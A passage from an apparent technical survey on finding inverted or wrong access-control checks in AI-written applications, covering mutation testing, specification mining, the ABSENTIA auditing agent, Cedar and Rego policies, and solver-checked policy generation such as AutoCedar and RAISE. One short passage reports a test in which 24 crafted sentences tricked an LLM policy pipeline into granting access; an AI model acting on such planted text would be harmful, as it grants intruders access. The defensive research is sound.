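If the bug is Version A, which fails all four of the school's tests, and the mutant is Version C, which fails only the visitor's test, their similarity is 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.5. SMART's average was 0.38, up from 0.26 for the earlier method, so its mutants usually fail some of the same tests as the real bug but are seldom close copies of it. The bugs came from general Java code, so these figures may not apply to access rules.

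Chang and colleagues set up a contest in which one model writes tests, another writes mutants that get past them, and each sees the other's results. On real Java bugs, their system detected 8.56% more faults than the best earlier method based on language models. But the system treats the starting program as correct, and the researchers used versions with known bugs only to score the tests, outside the contest. The result shows that such tests can catch faults introduced later, but not that they can find faults already in the program.

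Meta has applied model-written mutants to a problem close to access control. In its system, a model creates faults that would breach privacy or compliance rules, then writes tests that detect them. Wang and colleagues list Meta and Google among the companies that report success with mutation testing. As in the contest, a test written this way protects a privacy rule only if the rule is already correct.

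### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Mutation analysis compares each mutant with the existing program, so the intended policy plays no part in the score. The notation from earlier makes this precise. Let S be the set of requests that the tests check. The tests pass on the current code, so for every request q in S, the expected answer is P_impl(q). If a mutant implements the policy M, the tests detect it exactly when

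M(q) ≠ P_impl(q) for at least one q in S.

The intended policy, P, does not appear in this condition.

A model might derive four tests from Version C's own code, and all four would pass. If a tool then makes four mutants, each reversing one decision, the tests detect all of them, for a mutation score of 100%. But the mutant that reverses the decision about the visitor is the correct guard. The tests fail on it, and the tool counts that failure as a detected fault, which raises the score.

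Every decision in Version A is wrong, so each of the four mutants corrects one decision. Tests derived from the code detect all four mutants and again score 100%, even though every mutant is closer to what the school wants than Version A is.

Habib and colleagues found a similar weakness when the mistake was in the written policy. They added 24 sentences designed to trick their system into granting access. Nineteen of them produced well-formed rules that the five checks would accept, because the checks compare the rules with those same sentences.

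Shen (2023), in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*, explains that test cases represent the owner's security goals. Mutation analysis can reveal that the tests omit a goal, but not whether the goals they include are the right ones. If the expected answers come from the owner's table, Version C fails the visitor's test before anyone makes a mutant. Mutation analysis is then useful for finding cells of the table that have no test.

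When the tests' expected answers come from the code, the evidence of the mistake is among the detected mutants. Someone reading them might recognise one as the guard the school wanted. But testers normally study the mutants that survive, and in Ennahbaoui and El Hajji's procedure they can discard a mutant once a test has detected it.

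## Inferring the intended rule from the code

Nobody can tell from a guard alone whether it is right, but the rest of the program may show what the owner wanted. If nine functions that change grades admit only the record's teacher and a tenth admits everyone, the tenth is probably wrong. *Specification mining* automates this comparison. A tool examines how a program guards similar operations, infers the rule most of them follow, and reports the exceptions. It needs no written policy, so it suits applications that lack one.

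### Contradictions and common practice

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for two signs of a bug in operating-system code. One was a contradiction. For example, a Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null (pointed at nothing), then read data through it in the branch that runs only when it is null. The check and the read cannot both be right, and a tool can report the pair without determining which is wrong.

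The same reasoning could expose Version B, which refuses anyone who has logged in. Suppose `delete_grade` writes `caller.id` to a log after the guard. Only visitors get past the guard, and visitors have no ID, so either the guard or the log line is wrong.

The other sign was a departure from common practice. If a program locks a shared variable before using it in 999 places out of 1,000, the remaining place is probably a bug. Engler and colleagues ranked such exceptions with a standard statistical score:

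z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here *n* is the number of places where the rule could apply, *e* is the number that follow it, and p₀ is the share they expected to follow it, usually 0.9. A rule followed in 999 of 1,000 places scores 10.4, while one followed in four of five scores −0.75. They read the reports from the highest score down and stopped when false alarms became too frequent. Their six checkers found hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD.

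Ammons, Bodík and Larus named the method in *Mining Specifications* (2002) and learned rules from running programs instead of source code. Their tool records a program's calls to a library, groups the calls that involve the same object, and works out their usual order, such as opening a network connection, reading from it, and then closing it. The tool discards rare steps, on the assumption that a program that has passed some tests mostly behaves correctly.

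Records of real use can reveal access rules too. Shen describes how Bauer and colleagues mined access logs to find people whom a system wrongly refused. They looked for pairs of accesses that usually go together, and measured each pair's *confidence*:

confidence = records that contain both accesses / records that contain the first

If 20 teachers have read grades and 19 of them have also changed a grade, the confidence is 95%, and the twentieth teacher may be locked out by mistake. An administrator then decides whether the lockout is a mistake. The method finds only wrongful refusals, and it would miss a full inversion, because if the guard had always refused every teacher, the log would contain no grade changes by teachers and so no pattern to learn.

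### Mining rules about security checks

*AutoISES* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) applied the idea to Linux and to Xen, which lets several operating systems share one computer. Both have functions for checking permissions, and programmers must call the right one before each sensitive operation. In an older version of Linux, the ordinary functions for reading and writing files called the check, but a variant named `readv` did not, so users could reach files they had no right to open.

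AutoISES starts with a list of the checking functions. For each function, it collects the data that the program accesses after calling that function and keeps the items that the different cases have in common. For file access, it kept 22 items. It then looks for code that accesses the same items without calling the function. It inferred 84 rules and found eight real violations, five of which were exploitable. Developers confirmed seven of the eight.

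AutoISES would miss a backwards guard that calls the right checking function but refuses everyone who passes and admits everyone who fails. It treats everything after the call as protected, whatever the program does with the result. Tan and colleagues took this shortcut because working out what each function's results mean would have required a lot of manual work.

Web applications rarely have a standard set of checking functions, so a miner must first work out which conditions are guards. Son, McKinley and Shmatikov (2011), in *RoleCast*, did this in four steps:

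1. **Find the writes.** RoleCast lists every operation that adds, changes or deletes data in the database, and traces each path that leads to one. It ignores reads, because many applications let anyone read some of their data.
2. **Find conditions that look like guards.** When a security check fails, a page usually stops almost at once. For each condition, RoleCast divides the number of statements on the shortest path to the write by the number on the shortest path to the exit. It normally keeps conditions whose ratio is at least 100 and notes which variables they test.
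3. **Group the pages by role.** Administrators' pages and ordinary users' pages tend to use different files. RoleCast tries several groupings and chooses the one whose groups share the fewest files.
4. **Take a vote.** Within a group, a variable counts as part of the security check if at least half of the paths test it. RoleCast reports any path in the group that does not. It also reports writes with no check at all, and groups with only one path, since these leave nothing to compare.

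Suppose the teachers' pages in the school application lead to five writes, and the code checks `caller.role` before four of them. That is 80%, so RoleCast would report the fifth.

On 11 real applications, RoleCast found 13 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, with only three false alarms. It also found four unguarded writes that did little harm, such as updates to a counter. Without the grouping by role, it raised 34 false alarms, because a page for ordinary users then seemed to lack the administrators' check.

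The vote may have contributed less than these results suggest. When Son and colleagues raised the threshold from half of the paths to 90%, the results changed for only two of the 11 applications. They attribute this to many of the vulnerable writes having no check at all or belonging to a group with only one path. RoleCast would have reported those writes even without a vote.

RoleCast also records which variables a condition tests but not how it tests them, and Son and colleagues say that it will miss checks that test the right variable incorrectly. Version C and the correct guard both test `caller.role`, so the variables RoleCast records would not distinguish them.

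MACE, a tool from 2014, works out what the program has established about the caller at each request, not just whether a check is present, and looks for inconsistencies between requests. It found serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in five of seven web applications.

### When most of the code is wrong

All these tools that compare similar code rely on most of it being correct. Tan and colleagues state this assumption and limit their method to "reasonably mature" code. Linux fits that description because many people had worked on it for years, but a new application written by a coding agent may not.

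Suppose the school application has five functions that delete different kinds of record. All five should admit only the record's teacher and an administrator. An agent wrote Version C for one of them and copied it into three others, and the fifth function has the correct guard. What a miner reports depends on what it compares:

| What the miner compares | Rule it infers | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
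| Whether a guard exists | Every deletion needs a guard | Nothing |
| Which variables the guard tests | Every deletion must test the caller's role | Nothing |
| The guard's condition | Every deletion must refuse students and nobody else | The correct function |

The most detailed comparison gives the worst result, because someone who trusted its report would replace the only correct guard with a fifth copy of Version C.

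Engler and colleagues' score gives some protection in a small program, because a rule that holds in four places out of five scores only −0.75, and the exception would appear low in the list of likely bugs. But the score rises with more copies. If 39 functions out of 40 contain Version C, the rule inferred from them scores 1.58, and the one correct function moves up the list.

### Why one model's mistakes agree

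*Topic 7*, a set of slides on inferring software properties, describes mining as observing how "multiple programmers" use an interface and taking a vote. The vote is good evidence if the programmers make mistakes independently. Suppose each of the five guards has a 10% chance of being Version C. If the mistakes are independent, three or more guards are wrong in about 0.9% of applications. If an agent writes one guard and copies it everywhere, all five are wrong in 10% of applications, nearly 12 times as often. The miner then reports nothing, because no guard differs from the others.

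Programmers who work separately can also make different mistakes. Each operation has 15 wrong decision tables, so three faulty guards won't necessarily share the same one.

A single model lacks much of this independence. It brings the same habits to every function, and if the prompt doesn't mention visitors, it is likely to leave the same gap each time. Coding agents also read existing code before adding to it and tend to follow its conventions, so the first guard influences the later ones. Human programmers copy code too, but an agent can write 40 guards in an afternoon with nobody else contributing.

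Nobody appears to have measured how often a model repeats the same access-control mistake within an application. The nearest evidence comes from the study of 200 AI-built applications. When the researchers repeated tasks using OpenAI's models instead of the tools that had written the original code, some of the same vulnerabilities returned, so changing the model does not guarantee different mistakes. However, they chose tasks that had already gone wrong once, and they did not give the same tasks to human programmers.

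Human mistakes are not fully independent either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. The difference between people and models is therefore one of degree, and its size is unknown.

A miner could reduce the problem by counting identical guards as one vote. Version C and the correct guard would then have one vote each. The tool could report the conflict and ask the owner which is right, instead of treating the less common guard as the bug.

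### What pattern-based scanners cannot express

Developers use scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep to search source code for known patterns. These work well when a fault looks the same in every program. In an SQL injection, for example, text from a user becomes part of a database command and changes what the command does. A scanner can trace that text from the request to the database using rules written before the application existed.

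Access control has no such universal rule. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page that returns an invoice to any logged-in caller who supplies its number. This is a serious fault if each invoice belongs to one account, but correct if all users share their invoices. A scanner can detect that the page requires a login, but it cannot determine from a general pattern whether a login is enough. An inverted guard causes the same difficulty because the scanner finds a guard where it expects one.

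### ABSENTIA: one route at a time

The ABSENTIA system directs language models to infer what each part of an application should guarantee and then look for a way to violate that guarantee. It reads the source code without running it and begins by mapping the application's routes.

One agent identifies the application's framework, database and login library, and works out how the application decides who may see which records. Two more agents separately read the code that handles requests, then write search expressions for the ways this application declares routes, checks permissions, reads user input and queries its database. Ordinary software then runs the searches and links each route to the relevant files and lines. The resulting map gives the system a list of every route to work through, except any that the searches miss.

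An agent then takes each route in turn. It states in plain language what the route should guarantee, finds the code that enforces each guarantee, and tries to describe a request that the application would accept even though the guarantee forbids it. Duarte and colleagues call this *invariant falsification*. For Version C, a successful report might contain:

- **Inferred property:** only the record's teacher or an administrator may delete a grade.
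- **Enforcing code:** the `if` statement in `delete_grade`.
- **Violating request:** delete grade 7, sent without logging in.
- **Effect:** the grade disappears from the database.

The agent reports a problem only if it can describe such a request, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to check instead of a general suspicion. It also judges each route separately instead of relying on a majority vote, so forty copies of Version C would not cause it to flag one correct guard as a mistake.

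But the agent still infers the property from the application's code, including the guard it is supposed to check. If it reads Version C and concludes that the rule is "students may not delete grades", no request violates that rule. The agent needs another reason to think visitors should not delete grades either, such as the database structure or its general knowledge of schools. If the agent runs on the same model that wrote the guard, it may miss visitors again.

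### Results on the detection benchmark

Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on 30 published access-control vulnerabilities from 25 open-source web applications. Each case in this detection benchmark includes the vulnerable code and the developers' corrected version. The applications are large, with a median of 220 routes and about 151,000 lines of server code.

CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30 vulnerabilities, although Semgrep produced 6,398 reports about other things. ABSENTIA found 19. For 17 of those, it stopped reporting the fault once the developers had corrected it. It still reported the other two after they were corrected, so its original reports of them were not sound diagnoses.

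ABSENTIA ran on MiniMax-2.5, a model with downloadable weights. To see how much the model contributed by itself, the researchers gave it the same repositories without a map or a procedure:

| Set-up | Vulnerabilities found | Average reports per case | Reports that a second model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One route at a time | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
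| One route at a time, with properties and violating requests (ABSENTIA) | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Most of the improvement came from making the model look at every route. The undirected agent could take up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the job finished. When asked for a property and a violating request, the model found only one more vulnerability, which is within the normal variation between runs, but it produced a third fewer reports.

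It is less clear that this made the reports more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 checked a random sample against the code and confirmed 51% of ABSENTIA's reports. One of the researchers then judged 100 of the reports Claude had checked, without seeing its verdicts. Among the 73 that both treated as claims about access control, the researcher confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's reports and 43% of those from the simpler set-up. A reviewer can therefore expect to read two or more reports for each real fault, which is a lot of work when there are 77 reports.

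A full run cost a median of $44 and at most $316. After the code changes, ABSENTIA can keep its results for the routes that the change does not affect, a median of 37% of routes.

Of the 11 vulnerabilities that ABSENTIA missed, three were in routes that were not on the map. For the other eight, an agent read the right route but did not report the vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, found 22 of the 27 mapped vulnerabilities and MiniMax-2.5 found 19, but Sonnet missed one that MiniMax had found.

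Repeating the audit with the same model helped less than one might expect. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight smallest cases. It found four of the vulnerabilities every time, two in only some runs, and two never. This is direct evidence that a model repeats its mistakes, although it concerns reading code rather than writing it.

### How many of the checks were wrong, not missing

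Duarte and colleagues say that the 30 vulnerabilities include both missing checks and incorrect ones, but they do not count them. The official labels narrow the range only a little:

| Label on the advisory | Cases | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-862, missing authorization | 10 | Missing check |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | 1 | Wrong check |
| CWE-639, access through an identifier that the caller supplies | 15 | Could be either |
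| CWE-284 and CWE-285, general access-control labels | 4 | Could be either |

GCVE's *CWE-863 Incorrect Authorization* defines that label as a check that the program performs incorrectly, which is the closest match to an inverted guard. Going by the labels alone, between one and 20 of the 30 cases could involve a wrong check. A wrong check is not necessarily backwards, however. For example, the invoice page checks for a login when it should check for ownership, but it does not refuse the invoice's owner.

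The definition of a violation also limits what we can learn from the benchmark about inverted guards. Duarte and colleagues define a violation as something a logged-in caller with few privileges can do without permission. Taken literally, that would exclude Versions B and C, which refuse the student and wrongly admit only the visitor. Locking out the teacher would not count as a violation in any version. The result of 19 out of 30 therefore applies to access-control faults in general, and the rate for inverted guards could be higher or lower.

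### Evidence from outside the guard

To recognise Version C as a mistake, a tool or reviewer needs evidence of the owner's intention that does not come from the guard itself. An application usually contains several kinds, and each can mislead:

| Evidence | What it might show in the school application | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A comment says that unknown callers get no access | A model may write the comment by describing the faulty code |
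| Interface text | Only teachers and administrators see a delete button | Some permitted operations have no button |
| Names | A function called `may_delete` returns "yes", and the next line refuses the caller | A name such as `check_user` fits either answer |
| Database structure | Every grade has a `teacher_id` | Ownership does not settle what administrators may do |
| Sibling code | The function for changing grades admits only the record's teacher | An agent may have copied one mistake into every function |

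The name `may_delete` is enough to show that Version A is backwards, because the code refuses exactly the callers for whom that function returns true. Engler and colleagues used names in a similar way, as clues that programmers leave for one another. Names don't help with Version C, which never calls `may_delete`. The delete button is more useful there, because the page doesn't show it to visitors, but the guard lets them delete. The button also exposes the error in Versions A and B, which refuse the people who can see it.

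A tool can infer ownership rules from the structure of the database instead of from what most functions do. MOCGuard, which Duarte and colleagues cite, uses the database to infer which user owns each record, then looks for code that never checks the owner. *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications using a Catalog of Access Control Patterns* (Near and Jackson, 2016) instead compares applications with a prepared list of common access rules. Mistakes in the application don't affect such a list, but the list can't include a rule that only one school uses.

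Another program that does the same job can also be evidence. *A Security Policy Oracle* compares separate implementations of the same software and looks for permission checks that one has and another lacks. This works for standard libraries, which several teams may write independently. A small school's application has no second version, and one written by the same model could contain the same mistakes.

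Who produced the evidence and when matters most. In the memory experiment, the function's documentation was enough to show that the code was wrong. But when a model writes a whole application, its comments, page text, names and database structure may all reflect the same misunderstanding as the code. The owner's original instructions come from someone other than the model and predate the code. Even a short instruction such as "teachers can delete their students' grades" would show that Versions A and B are wrong, though it would not expose Version C.

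## Checking access policies against written requirements

The owner's instructions are good evidence of what a guard should do, but comparing them with the code is slow when the guards are scattered through an application. The comparison is easier if all the access rules are in one place, in a language simple enough for software to analyse.

### Rules outside the application

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) uses a to-do-list application to illustrate the problems with writing access rules into application code. The application protects each list with four nested conditions, and a programmer can easily drop a `not` or nest the conditions wrongly. An auditor has to read the code to find out who can do what, and adding a role may mean editing many functions.

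With a policy language, each guard shrinks to a single call. The application sends the request to an authorization engine, which does the same job as XACML's policy decision point. Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In Cedar, the rule for deleting a grade could be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"deleteGrade", resource is Grade)
when { principal.role == "admin" || resource.teacher == principal };
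```

In Cedar, the `principal` is the caller. A `permit` rule grants access and a `forbid` rule denies it. According to Cedar's security guide, the engine refuses a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and one matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. AWS has proved that the engine's design has both properties, and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

Refusal by default prevents some of the mistakes described earlier. A role that no rule covers gets no access, and adding a `forbid` rule really does tighten a policy, unlike adding a second row-level policy in PostgreSQL. But Version C is still easy to write:

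```
permit (principal, action == Action::"deleteGrade", resource is Grade)
unless { principal.role == "student" };
```

Cedar accepts this rule, and its guide makes users responsible for writing correct policies.

The engine also ignores any rule that causes an error, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Ignoring a `permit` rule can only refuse more callers, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can let someone in. Suppose a `forbid` rule blocks suspended teachers by reading a `suspended` field, and one suspended teacher's record lacks that field. The engine skips the rule, and the teacher can still delete grades. Cedar's validator can catch this in advance by comparing the rules with a *schema*, which lists the types of caller and resource and the fields each one has.

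Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, another widely used engine. The same rule in Rego could be:

```
default allow := false
allow if input.caller.role == "admin"
allow if input.caller.id == input.grade.teacher_id
```

Either `allow` rule is enough to grant access. The first line matters because Rego doesn't refuse requests by default. Without that line, a request that matches neither rule produces no result, which Open Policy Agent's *policy language* page calls an "undefined decision". The application then has to treat the missing result as a refusal.

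### From sentences to Rego

Owners write their requirements in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested how well Claude does this. They describe four mistakes that compiling the policy does not reveal:

| Mistake | Example of a requirement | What the model writes |
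|---|---|---|
| Missing deny rule | Students may not delete grades | A default refusal, with no rule about students |
| Dropped condition | Teachers may change grades for their own classes | Any teacher may change any grade |
| A role instead of a person | The assigned nurse may read the record | Any nurse may read the record |
| Missing default | Administrators may delete grades | A rule that gives no answer for anyone else |

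Gupta describes a related mistake in SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*. Models often write the exception to a restriction but leave out the restriction itself.

The experiment used 372 sentences from an existing collection of access-control requirements. In one arm, Claude received each sentence with a single fixed prompt. In the other, a pipeline had Claude split each sentence into parts, such as the caller, the action and the condition, and checked those parts against a list of valid names. Claude then wrote the policy in Rego and could correct it using up to three rounds of error messages. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker, and passed generated tests of a request it should allow and one it should refuse.

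| | Single prompt | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences attempted | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
| Correct policies | 57 of 372 (15.3%) | 187 of 372 (50.3%) |
| Correct policies for the 77 sentences both attempted | 57 of 77 (74.0%) | 70 of 77 (90.9%) |

The pipeline got 130 more policies right than the single prompt did, and 117 of those were for sentences where the single prompt produced no Rego. The other 13 came from writing better Rego for the same sentence. An empty reply is a failure, but the user sees it at once and it grants nobody access.

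The figures for particular mistakes rest on very few policies. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy report that the single prompt got five of eight deny rules wrong (62.5%), while the pipeline got one wrong. Even if those eight were a random sample, the true rate for the single prompt could be from about 25% to 90%. The single prompt also left out three of five ownership conditions and four of nine conditions about a record's status.

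The pipeline included all 14 of those conditions, helped by a built-in check for the same conditions the study measured. The check searches each requirement for phrases such as "their own records" and returns the policy to the model if the matching condition is missing.

A missing deny rule also probably does no harm by itself. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy write that such a policy "enforces nothing", but their example of the mistake includes `default allow := false`, which denies access to everyone by default, including students. Cedar's policy guide calls this an *implicit deny*, as opposed to the *explicit deny* of a matching `forbid` rule.

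The difference matters when rules combine. Suppose one sentence lets all staff change grades and another bars staff who are on leave. If the model omits the deny rule for the second sentence, staff on leave can still change grades. In Rego, even including the deny rule may not help, because `deny` is only a name and has no effect unless the application or the `allow` rule checks it. The study does not report how many of the five faulty policies would have let anyone in once combined with other rules.

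Refusal by default also makes negative tests easier to pass, since a policy that refuses everyone passes all of them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) report in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* that in an earlier version of the pipeline, 98.9% of policies passed their negative test but only 82.2% passed the positive one. They blame the failures mainly on badly generated tests. Both kinds of test came from the same reading of the sentence as the policy, so a policy based on a misreading could pass both. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate test generation from policy generation.

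### Symbolic checking

A *symbolic check* covers every possible request at once, whereas a test tries one. Software translates the policy into a logical formula in which the caller, the resource and the circumstances are unknowns. A program called an *SMT solver* then searches for values that make the formula true. To find out whether Version C admits anyone whom the correct rule refuses, the formula would be:

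(role ≠ student) and not (role = admin or caller = the record's teacher)

Any solution is a *counterexample*, a request that Version C wrongly permits. Among the four callers in the school example, the visitor is the only solution. If a formula has no solution, the solver has proved that no such request exists.

In a real application, the solver can find callers that nobody thought to test. For Version C, it could also return a parent, a teacher from another class or a caller whose role is blank, because the formula excludes none of them.

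Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar with this kind of analysis in mind and left out general loops. They describe its translation into formulas as sound, complete and decidable, which means that the solver finds a counterexample if one exists, reports no false ones, and can always reach an answer. On their example policies, translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

Cutler and colleagues also show how the method can find access that a policy wrongly refuses. In their to-do-list application, one rule lets every user create lists and see their own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. They merged the two into a single rule and had the solver compare the old and new policies. The solver returned a case in which an intern could no longer see their own lists, because the merged rule applied the restriction on interns to both actions.

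### Ceilings, floors and liveness

Comparing two policies works only if one of them is known to be right, and an owner who had a correct policy could simply use it. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, check a policy against partial statements of intent instead. Let A be the set of requests for one operation that the policy allows. The policy can then face three kinds of check:

- A *ceiling* C is the most the policy may allow: A ⊆ C.
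- A *floor* F is the least it must allow: F ⊆ A.
- A *liveness* check requires it to allow at least one request from a set L: A ∩ L ≠ ∅.

A counterexample to a ceiling is a request the policy wrongly permits, and a counterexample to a floor is one it wrongly refuses. A failed liveness check has no single counterexample, because the check fails only when the policy refuses every request in the set.

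For deleting a grade, all three sets contain the record's teacher and the administrator:

| Policy | Callers allowed | Ceiling | Floor | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | Teacher, administrator | pass | pass | pass |
| Version A | Visitor, student | fail | fail | fail |
| Version B | Visitor | fail | fail | fail |
| Version C | Visitor, teacher, administrator | fail | pass | pass |
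| No guard | Everyone | fail | pass | pass |
| Refuse everyone | Nobody | pass | fail | fail |

Version C passes the floor because the teacher and the administrator can both delete grades, but it fails the ceiling because the visitor can too. Version B fails both because it allows the visitor and refuses the teacher. A policy that refuses everyone passes only the ceiling, so a checker that tests only for excess access would approve it.

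Of the 16 possible tables of decisions, four pass the ceiling, four pass the floor, and only the correct one passes both. Liveness is weaker than a floor, so checking it with the ceiling leaves the correct table and two wrong ones, one that locks out the teacher and one that locks out the administrator.

The ceiling and the floor can also differ. Suppose the owner has said that teachers must be able to delete grades and that visitors and students must not, but has not mentioned administrators. The floor then contains only teachers, while the ceiling contains both teachers and administrators, so a policy may either admit or refuse administrators.

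### AutoCedar: agreeing on the requirements first

Vatsa and colleagues' system, AutoCedar, builds ceilings and floors from a requirements document before a model writes the final policy. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves the pieces along the way:

1. **Vocabulary.** The model proposes a schema, such as "every grade has a teacher". The reviewer has to catch mistakes here, because every later check uses this vocabulary. If the schema records only that someone is *a* teacher, no rule can single out the teacher of a particular record.
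2. **Ways to gain access.** For each operation, the model lists the separate ways to gain access and the restrictions that apply to all of them. If the document does not say whether the list is complete, the system puts the question to the reviewer.
3. **Conditions.** The model turns each sentence into a small Cedar condition. The solver rejects a condition that every request meets or that none can meet. The reviewer sees the rest in plain English beside the original sentence.
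4. **Bounds.** Ordinary software calculates the floors and ceilings. The floor for each way in combines its conditions with the restrictions. If the list is complete, the ceiling consists of all the floors together. Otherwise, each restriction becomes a ceiling by itself.
5. **Policy.** The model writes a policy and the solver checks it. After a failed ceiling, the model receives an instruction to tighten the policy, along with the counterexample. After a failed floor, the instruction is to loosen it. The model has 20 attempts by default and cannot change the bounds.

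In the school application, the reviewer's answer in step 2 determines whether Version C passes. Suppose the document says that the record's teacher and administrators may delete grades and students may not. If the reviewer says others may also have access, the only ceiling is "anyone except students", and Version C passes every check. If the reviewer says the list is complete, the ceiling contains only the teacher and administrators, so Version C fails. The reviewer doesn't need to think of visitors to give the right answer.

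The checks cover only operations that the document allows or restricts. Cedar denies other operations by default, but a broadly written `permit` rule could allow one of them, and AutoCedar would not detect this.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements, each with a reference policy that software had compiled separately. They compared it with a single direct prompt, using the model GPT-6-Luna and the same schema for both. The solver check showed that AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) for the direct prompt.

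Three of AutoCedar's 22 failures were runs that did not finish. In the other 19, the policy passed every check in its plan, but the plan was wrong. In 17 of those, a floor included requests that the reference policy refuses, so the policy had to grant wrongful access to pass. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so it is unclear whether an owner would have caught these mistakes. The 200 requirements were also more explicit than most real documents, because a model wrote them from structured specifications.

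A separate test used 316 requests based on real requirements documents, and each system wrote its own schemas. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. Nearly all of direct generation's errors came from one set of health-record requirements, where it decided 51 of 189 expressible requests correctly. On the course-registration and conference requirements, it decided 58 of 64 expressible requests correctly, while AutoCedar decided all 89 of its expressible requests correctly.

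Vatsa and colleagues also built CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks that each come with a schema and a plan of checks. AutoCedar passed all 221 with each of the two models tested, needing fewer than three attempts on average. This shows that a model can find a policy that satisfies a given plan, but it does not test whether the plan is right. On 100 of the tasks, a single attempt without feedback passed 85, repeated attempts with the solver's raw output passed 94, and repeated attempts that added the instructions to tighten or loosen passed all 100.

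When AutoCedar calculates the bounds itself, a model is hardly needed to write the final policy. Vatsa and colleagues point out that the floors are already valid Cedar rules, and that joining them produces a policy that passes every check. The improvement over direct generation on the 200 requirements therefore probably comes more from working out the requirements first than from the repair loop.

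### When the checks include no floor

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a related system without a floor, in which a model writes Cedar rules that limit what AI agents can do. Software checks for invalid syntax, contradictions and rules with no effect, and another model judges whether the rules match the written policy.

Mondl and colleagues applied the rules to recorded runs of agents that handle medical records. On ordinary tasks, with no attempt to mislead the agent, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The researchers present this high blocking rate as evidence that the rules cover more of the written policy than an earlier hand-coded version did. Some of the blocked writes did break that policy, for example because the agent had not obtained confirmation. But rules that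 refused every write would have had an even higher blocking rate, so the test should also set a minimum number of legitimate writes that the rules must allow.

### RAISE: training a model on failed checks

AutoCedar needs several model calls and a plan for every policy. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested whether a small model could learn to write a correct policy in one attempt. They created CedarInstruct, a set of 5,800 invented scenarios from 44 domains, each with a written requirement, a schema, a correct policy and a plan averaging about eight checks. Vatsa and Eiers also worked on AutoCedar.

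The test used 375 held-out scenarios. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.87% of them, but only 33.60% of its policies passed every check. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time, but its policies passed every check in only 30.67% of scenarios. Both models passed more than 70% of the checks in a scenario on average, so many of the wrong policies were partly right.

The models' policies allowed too much access more often than too little. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the ceilings and 20.3% of the floors and liveness checks, while Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively. A full inversion would fail both a ceiling and a floor for the same operation, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

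The paper includes an example of a policy that looks correct but isn't. The requirement bars finance managers from issuing payments outside business hours. It also bars them from paying unapproved invoices unless they are on the company's network. The faulty policy puts the network exception in a second `permit` rule that doesn't mention business hours, so a manager on the network can issue payments at night. The rule for grades under appeal had the same fault. A `forbid` rule for all payments outside business hours would fix the payment policy.

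Zhou and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-9B in two stages. In the first, it learned from 4,386 requirements paired with correct policies. Its success rate rose from 2.67% to 42.93%, partly because it learned to write valid Cedar, which it had previously done less than half the time.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several policies for each requirement and learns from the ones that succeed. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a requirement when all eight of its policies fail, because there is no success to prefer. This happened in 39% of the groups. The best of the six training methods, RAISE-OC, handles these cases as follows:

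1. It finds the checks that the eight policies failed most often, up to a limit of four.
2. It adds a description of one failed check to the original prompt, with a counterexample if the solver found one. Each selected check gets its own prompt.
3. The model writes eight new policies, and the solver tests each against the whole plan.
4. The model learns from the results as if it had received only the original prompt, so it does not come to depend on the hint.

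Step 4 requires a correction, because the model wrote the new policies with help. The training multiplies the effect of each word, or part of a word, by:

weight = probability without the hint / probability with the hint

A successful policy therefore has little influence if the model would hardly ever have written it without the hint.

RAISE-OC raised the success rate to 46.93%, succeeding in 15 more scenarios than after the first stage. The other five methods changed the rate by less than one percentage point in either direction. On a larger model, RAISE-OC gained only six scenarios. Zhou and colleagues ran each method once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

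Showing the same feedback to the model when it writes a policy helps much more. After the first stage of training, the 9B model's success rate rose from 42.93% to 64.00% when it could use the failed checks and counterexamples to repair its policy once. The rate rose to only 45.33% when the model was told just that its policy had failed. An organisation that already has a plan of checks would therefore gain more from using it to repair each policy than from this second stage of training.

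The small model's lead over GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is weaker evidence than it appears, because AutoCedar, running on GPT-5.5, produced the plans for both the training and the test scenarios. Where a requirement is ambiguous, the small model could have learned from its training which reading AutoCedar tends to use, while the other two models had no such training. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the training and test scenarios share the same 44 domains.

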